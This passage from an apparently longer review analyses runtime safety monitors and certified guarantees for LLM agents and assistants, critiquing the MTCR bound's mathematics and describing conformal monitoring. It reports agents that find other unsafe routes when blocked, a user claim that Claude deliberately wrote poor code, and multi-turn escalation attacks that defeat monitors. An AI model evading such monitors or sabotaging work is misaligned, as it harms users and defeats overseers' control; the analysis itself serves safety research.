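The guarantee depends on several assumptions that are realistic for a file system but doubtful for a conversation. An engineer can list an agent's tools and the possible results of each call, but can't list every possible reply. Sorting replies into "harmless" and "harmful" would require a classifier, and the guarantee would be only as good as that classifier, as with SpecGuard's facts.

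Baheri and Wei also assume that the same call in the same state has the same chances of each outcome, regardless of what happened before or which model made the call. This fits a file system, which deletes a file in the same way for every agent. But a person who reads "your formula is important" for the fiftieth time may react very differently from someone who reads it once, and a short list of facts is unlikely to capture the difference.

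The unsafe states also have to be as clear as they were in the landing study. This is true of deleting a database but not of reinforcing a delusion. And the method assumes that stopping is always safe. An agent can usually leave a file task unfinished without causing harm, but an assistant that suddenly stops answering someone who is thinking about suicide might make things worse.

The filter limits only the harms that an engineer has described as states, so it can miss harmful text sent through a tool. If it permits an agent to send an email after confirmation, it doesn't check the email's content. It also wouldn't detect an agent that deliberately writes poor code into a file it may edit, which some users accused Claude of doing.

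Even for tools, the chosen facts may leave out something important. Baheri and Wei tested for this by checking whether the previous state helps predict the next state when the current state and call are known. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected the gap in four of seven cases. They stress that passing the test doesn't prove the facts are complete. An engineer can add a safety margin to allow for history that the facts don't capture, but has to guess how much influence that history has.

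### What an unseen change of mode does to each monitor

Suppose a provider switches an agent to a different model overnight and tells nobody. The four monitors would be affected in different ways:

| Monitor | Where its states come from | What it guarantees | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues' automaton | the last action in recorded runs | nothing about failure | the arrows probably still fit, but the alarm thresholds may not |
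| ProbGuard | facts chosen by an expert | an error margin for the risk, given enough data from the same agent | the risk estimates are out of date |
| SpecGuard | rules over facts read from the text | exact detection of forbidden patterns in those facts | the rules still apply, but the detectors may miss new wording |
| Baheri and Wei's filter | facts chosen by an engineer | a limit on the chance of listed harms | the limit still holds if the tools work as before |

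A provider could combine them, for example by using the filter to limit irreversible tool calls and checking replies against written rules. ProbGuard's estimates or the learned automaton could then help decide which runs a person should review, where a mistake wastes only some attention.

### Blocking actions and finishing the task

Blocking an agent's dangerous calls doesn't ensure that it does its task well. In a study described in a survey by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax". They also find that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps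 or short sequences.

The evidence for the tax comes from one study. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims as very low, which means further research would probably change the figures substantially.

Baheri and Wei found that the filter can even raise a model's success rate. One of their smaller models succeeded in only 3.3% of runs without the filter, because it tried to change file permissions before getting confirmation. When the filter blocked this call and let the model try again, the model went back for the confirmation, and its success rate rose to 38.7%. The smallest model made the same mistake but, at its most predictable setting, never recovered from it, so it stopped safely in every run without completing the task.

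## A certified safety bound across conversation modes

Baheri and Wei's filter limits what an agent can do with its tools, but it doesn't check what an assistant writes. In August 2026, researchers published a method for text, Multi-Turn Certified Robustness (MTCR), meant to guarantee a minimum chance that every reply in a conversation is safe. It divides conversations into modes and treats turns that stay in a mode separately from turns that switch modes. The landing study similarly calculated safety within each flight mode and then checked the switches. MTCR's basic inequality is correct, but part of the theory built on it contradicts its own definitions, and its published figures are not worst-case guarantees.

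### Why multiplying per-turn safety gives so little

MTCR represents the conversation so far as a list of numbers, called its state. At each turn, an attacker who knows the state picks a message from a permitted set, and the model draws its reply at random. The assistant's *k*-turn robustness is

ρₖ = the lowest chance, over all such attackers, that turns 1 to *k* are all safe

Let *p* be the lowest chance that the next reply is safe, over every safe state and every permitted message. Each turn is then safe with probability at least *p*, whatever safe turns came before it, so

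ρₖ ≥ *p*^*k*

If *p* is 0.95, the lower bound on the chance that every turn is safe is 0.77 after 5 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. The bound is low because it treats the conversation as if it were in its most dangerous state at every turn, so the actual failure rate over twenty turns can be far below 64%. For example, if nineteen turns are each 99.9% safe and one is 95% safe, the chance that all twenty are safe is 93%.

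Improving on the bound *p*^*k* requires some knowledge of how conversations move between states. The MTCR paper shows this with a system in which every turn is safe with probability *p* regardless of the history. The probability that all *k* turns are safe is then exactly *p*^*k*, so no method can give a better bound.

### The mode bound

Suppose the modes cover all safe states. Within any mode, a turn has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being safe and leaving the conversation in that mode. A turn that switches modes is safe with probability at least γ. For a conversation of *k* turns with τ switches, MTCR gives

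ρₖ ≥ (1/κ)(1 − δ)^(*k*−τ) γ^τ

where κ is the largest number of modes that any one state belongs to. If modes don't overlap, κ is 1. The rest of the formula multiplies one factor for each turn, 1 − δ for the *k* − τ turns that stay and γ for the τ turns that switch. This works even against an attacker who adapts, because each factor already assumes the worst state and message.

The designers' argument for dividing by κ is faulty. They describe an error that overlap between modes could cause at each turn of the conversation, but correct for it only once. The correction isn't needed, because each mode's limit applies to every state in that mode, including states it shares with other modes. This flaw doesn't affect their main results, which have κ = 1.

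With δ = 0.02, γ = 0.7 and no overlap, twenty turns give these bounds:

| Switches | Calculation | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98²⁰ | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.98¹⁹ × 0.7 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.98¹⁰ × 0.7¹⁰ | 0.02 |

One mode switch lowers the bound about as much as 18 turns without a switch. A useful guarantee therefore needs a limit on how often the assistant switches modes, like the dwell-time condition for switched controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses such a condition to decide when a machine can safely return from a cautious controller to a high-performance one.

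A user can change the subject with every message, so nothing in a chat enforces a dwell time. Someone who can force a switch at every turn reduces the bound to 0.7²⁰, or 0.0008. If the riskiest turns are those that stay in a mode, an attacker can lead the conversation into that mode and keep it there. In both cases, the bound loses most of its advantage over simple multiplication.

A dwell time would also achieve less here than in Hespanha and Morse's theorem, because MTCR's bound falls with every turn. Even with no switches, 98% safety per turn guarantees less than 90% safety over six turns. Guaranteeing 90% over a hundred turns would require about 99.9% per turn.

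### Two errors in the theory

MTCR's designers try to slow this decline with a property they call persistence. They define a state's safety margin as its distance from the nearest unsafe state. A conversation is persistent at rate β if, whatever the attacker does, the next state has a probability of at least β of being safe and keeping a set share of the current margin. From this they derive

ρₖ ≥ β^*k*

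and claim that it improves on *p*^*k* because β is greater than *p*.

The designers' definition means that β can't be greater than *p*, because a reply counts towards *p* if it is safe, but towards β only if it also preserves enough of the margin. Suppose that in the worst situation 80 of 100 replies are safe, and 5 of those 80 use up too much of the margin. Then *p* is 0.80 and β is at most 0.75, so the guarantee for five turns falls from 0.33 to 0.24. The designers report a simulation in which the persistence guarantee is more than 21 times the multiplication guarantee at 100 turns, but it uses β = 0.98 and a per-turn safety of 0.95. Their notation suggests that 0.95 is an average and not the worst case. Even so, the worst case can't be higher than the average, so β can't be higher than 0.95.

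The other error is in a formula that combines persistence with modes. It starts with β^*k* and then divides by β once for each turn that stays in its mode. There are *k* − τ such turns, so all but τ of the βs cancel:

combined bound = β^τ × mode bound

Since β is at most 1, the combined bound can equal the mode bound but never exceed it. The published results for Meta's Llama 2 show the opposite:

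| Bound | 5 turns | 10 turns | 15 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence only | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Modes only | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Combined | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The bottom row, which the designers use as their main result, should be no higher than the row above it. The printed algorithm doesn't explain the difference. It sets the value of every mode except the starting one to zero, and these values stay at zero. The last step takes the lowest value over all modes, so when the modes are separate, the combined bound is always zero. The program that produced the table must have differed from the printed algorithm.

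The designers' estimate of how much modes help is also flawed. They report that with one switch in 50 turns, the mode bound is 3.38 times as high as simple multiplication. But they set γ to 0.7 while multiplying 0.95 by itself 50 times. If a switching turn may be as little as 70% safe, then *p*, the worst case over all turns, is at most 0.7. The average could still be 0.95, but multiplying averages doesn't give a valid bound, as the designers note elsewhere. With *p* at 0.7, multiplication guarantees practically nothing after 50 turns, so modes would help far more than the designers report, as long as something limited the conversation to one switch.

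### Results for six older models

The designers tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on 150 harmful prompts about violence, illegal activities and hate speech. The certified bound covers an attacker who can change up to five characters in each message. The designers also ran an escalating attack that goes beyond this limit. One example begins with home improvement, moves on to locks and the tools for maintaining them, and ends with a request for a lock-picking tutorial. The last two columns show how often each model stayed safe throughout this attack, in 100 trials.

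| Model | MTCR bound, 5 turns | MTCR bound, 10 turns | Observed, 5 turns | Observed, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.32 | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.28 | 74% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.44 | 0.22 | 65% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 62% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 55% | 38% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.28 | 0.08 | 46% | 30% |

The observed rates are all above the bounds, which the designers take as confirmation. But a test can only disprove a lower bound, by finding a result below it, because an untried attack might do more damage. The rates are also oddly regular. They fall by 16 or 17 points between five and ten turns in every model, although with 100 independent trials per figure, chance alone should make the falls differ by several points.

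Taken at face value, the bounds still behave almost exactly like repeated multiplication. Llama 2's bounds at 5, 10, 15 and 20 turns equal 0.815 raised to the number of turns. Plain multiplication used 0.78, so accounting for modes and their persistence raised the per-turn figure by about 0.035. That gain is smaller than the sampling uncertainty, which is about 0.08 in either direction for a rate near 0.8 measured on 100 samples.

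As support for persistence, the designers also note that GPT-4o keeps 58% of its five-turn bound at ten turns, while Vicuna keeps only 29%. These shares would be nearly the same if each turn simply multiplied the bound by a fixed factor. The second five turns would then preserve the same share as the first five, which is 55% for GPT-4o and 28% for Vicuna.

### Averages in place of worst cases

The theory defines safety within a mode by the most dangerous state and message, but the experiments estimated it as the share of safe replies to 100 prompts altered with random typing errors. If one altered prompt in a thousand gets a harmful answer, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of missing all of them, while an attacker can keep trying until one works. The figure of 0.55 for GPT-4o therefore estimates safety under random typing errors and does not guarantee it against the worst ones.

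The method for judging replies also adds uncertainty. By default, a program counted a reply as safe if it contained a refusal such as "I cannot", and as unsafe if it contained a listed phrase such as "how to make" and no refusal. An answer about how to make a home more secure would count as unsafe, and a lock-picking tutorial might pass if it avoided the listed phrases. With a trained classifier instead of phrase matching, Llama 2's five-turn bound changed only from 0.36 to 0.33.

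Five characters is also a very small change. The misspelling "pick a lok" is within the limit, but rewording the request to ask how to open a door without its key is far outside it. The designers' list of permitted changes includes deleting the word "detailed", which takes at least eight edits. Allowing seven changed characters instead of five lowers Llama 2's bound from 0.36 to 0.24, so extending the method to whole rewritten sentences would probably leave no useful guarantee. The designers acknowledge that the formal result doesn't cover persuasion or gradual escalation. It also doesn't cover Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, where the content of his messages mattered rather than their spelling.

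Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, argue that guarantees covering small changes to a single input don't naturally suit attacks on language models. They write 100 related questions for each harmful goal, draw 50 random five-question sequences from them, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the chance of a catastrophic answer. For Claude Sonnet 4, the typical interval in cybercrime scenarios was 20% to 47% when the choice of the next question depended on whether the model had refused the last one. The sequences vary in subject and wording, but the interval describes an average over them, so an attacker who writes better questions could succeed more often.

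*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) trains a neural network to act as a barrier certificate for conversations, but its theorem applies to a learned approximation of the conversation, not to the assistant itself.

### Modes found by clustering

MTCR found modes by grouping 500 safe conversations into four clusters. A small language model first turned each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A standard algorithm, k-means, then found four centres and assigned each conversation to the nearest one. A conversation about the weather, for instance, might belong to a cluster of general enquiries.

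Conversations in the same cluster have similar content, but the assistant may not behave the same way in all of them. The novelist and the person with delusions described earlier could end up in the same cluster because both mention secret messages on television, but a vivid reply would endanger only the person with delusions. Because the designers used averages for each cluster, a poor grouping can hide the dangerous conversations completely. If they had measured the true worst case in each cluster, a poor grouping would only have lowered the bound.

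All 500 conversations were safe, so the clusters may not represent the states that a conversation passes through before a harmful reply. The designers acknowledge this and suggest including attacks in future. The theorem also requires the modes to cover every safe state, but the designers drew each mode's boundary to contain only 90% of its cluster. Up to a tenth of the conversations used to find the modes can therefore lie outside all of them, where the mode bound doesn't apply.

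Long conversations could cause a more basic failure. By default, the model that produced the numbers ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces, according to the documentation luciancap001 quotes in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*. Many conversations pass that length within a few turns. Unless the designers handled longer ones differently, later messages couldn't change the assigned mode, and the method would count no further switches.

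Dividing conversations into more modes doesn't necessarily improve the bound. Llama 2's five-turn bound was 0.39 with two modes, 0.36 with four and 0.25 with eight. Smaller modes should contain more similar conversations, but they also create more boundaries to cross. With eight modes, some states belonged to three at once.

### Switches that a provider can count

Accounting separately for staying and switching is more useful when the switches are events in the provider's own software, such as compactions and fallbacks. The provider can count these events, limit them, and run tests that start immediately after one.

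Suppose tests suggest that ordinary turns are 99.9% safe and that the first turn after a compaction is 99% safe. For a conversation of 100 turns with two compactions, the estimate is

0.999⁹⁸ × 0.99² = 0.89

The 98 ordinary turns alone would reduce the figure to 0.91, and the two compactions alone to 0.98. Improving ordinary replies or shortening the conversation would therefore help more than removing the compactions. If the first turn after a compaction were only 70% safe, the compactions would be the main problem. To support these two rates, testers would need about 3,000 ordinary turns and 300 turns after a compaction, all with no failures. The result would be too optimistic if turns late in a conversation are less safe than the ones tested.

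### A guarantee without modes

In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) guarantee that a monitor will stop a chosen share of attacks before the user sees an unsafe reply. They don't need to identify modes or calculate the safety of each turn. After the assistant writes each reply, the monitor scores the conversation, giving low scores to suspicious conversations. If the score is at or below a threshold, the monitor withholds the reply and ends the conversation.

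To set the threshold, the provider needs attack conversations in which someone has marked the first unsafe reply. Suppose it has 99 and wants to stop 90% of future attacks. For each conversation, it finds the lowest score up to and including the first unsafe reply. Any threshold at or above that score would have stopped the attack in time. The provider sorts the 99 lowest scores in ascending order and uses the 90th as its threshold. If a new attack comes from the same source as the first 99, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The threshold therefore has at least a 90% chance of stopping the new attack in time.

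This technique, conformal prediction, works with any model and any score. Later turns can depend on earlier ones in any way because the ranking compares whole conversations. A bad score doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it makes the monitor stop more harmless conversations, as does having too few example attacks. With only 15 attacks, a provider that demanded a 95% guarantee would have to stop every conversation at the first turn.

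Zhang and colleagues tried 78 combinations of test data, settings and classifiers and found no violation of the guarantee. When the monitor stopped 5% of harmless conversations, 3.8% of automated attacks on GPT-5 got through, as did 19.8% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash that used human-written prompts. Reducing the 19.8% to 10% would mean interrupting more harmless conversations.

The guarantee covers attacks on average, so a monitor that stops 90% of them could still miss every attack of one rare kind. It also requires new attacks to resemble those used to set the monitor's threshold. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all. An unannounced change of model could make the guarantee fail in the same way, because the conversations used to set the threshold would contain replies from a different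 assistant. The provider would have to collect new conversations after each change.

The same calculation could apply to users who aren't attacking anything. A provider could take conversations like those Moore and colleagues studied, mark the first reply in each that endorsed a delusion, and use these conversations to set a threshold. With one conversation from each of their 18 participants, the strongest guarantee short of stopping everyone would be 18/19, or about 95%. The threshold would then be the highest of the 18 numbers, so a single conversation that looked normal until the harmful reply could make the monitor interrupt a large share of ordinary users.
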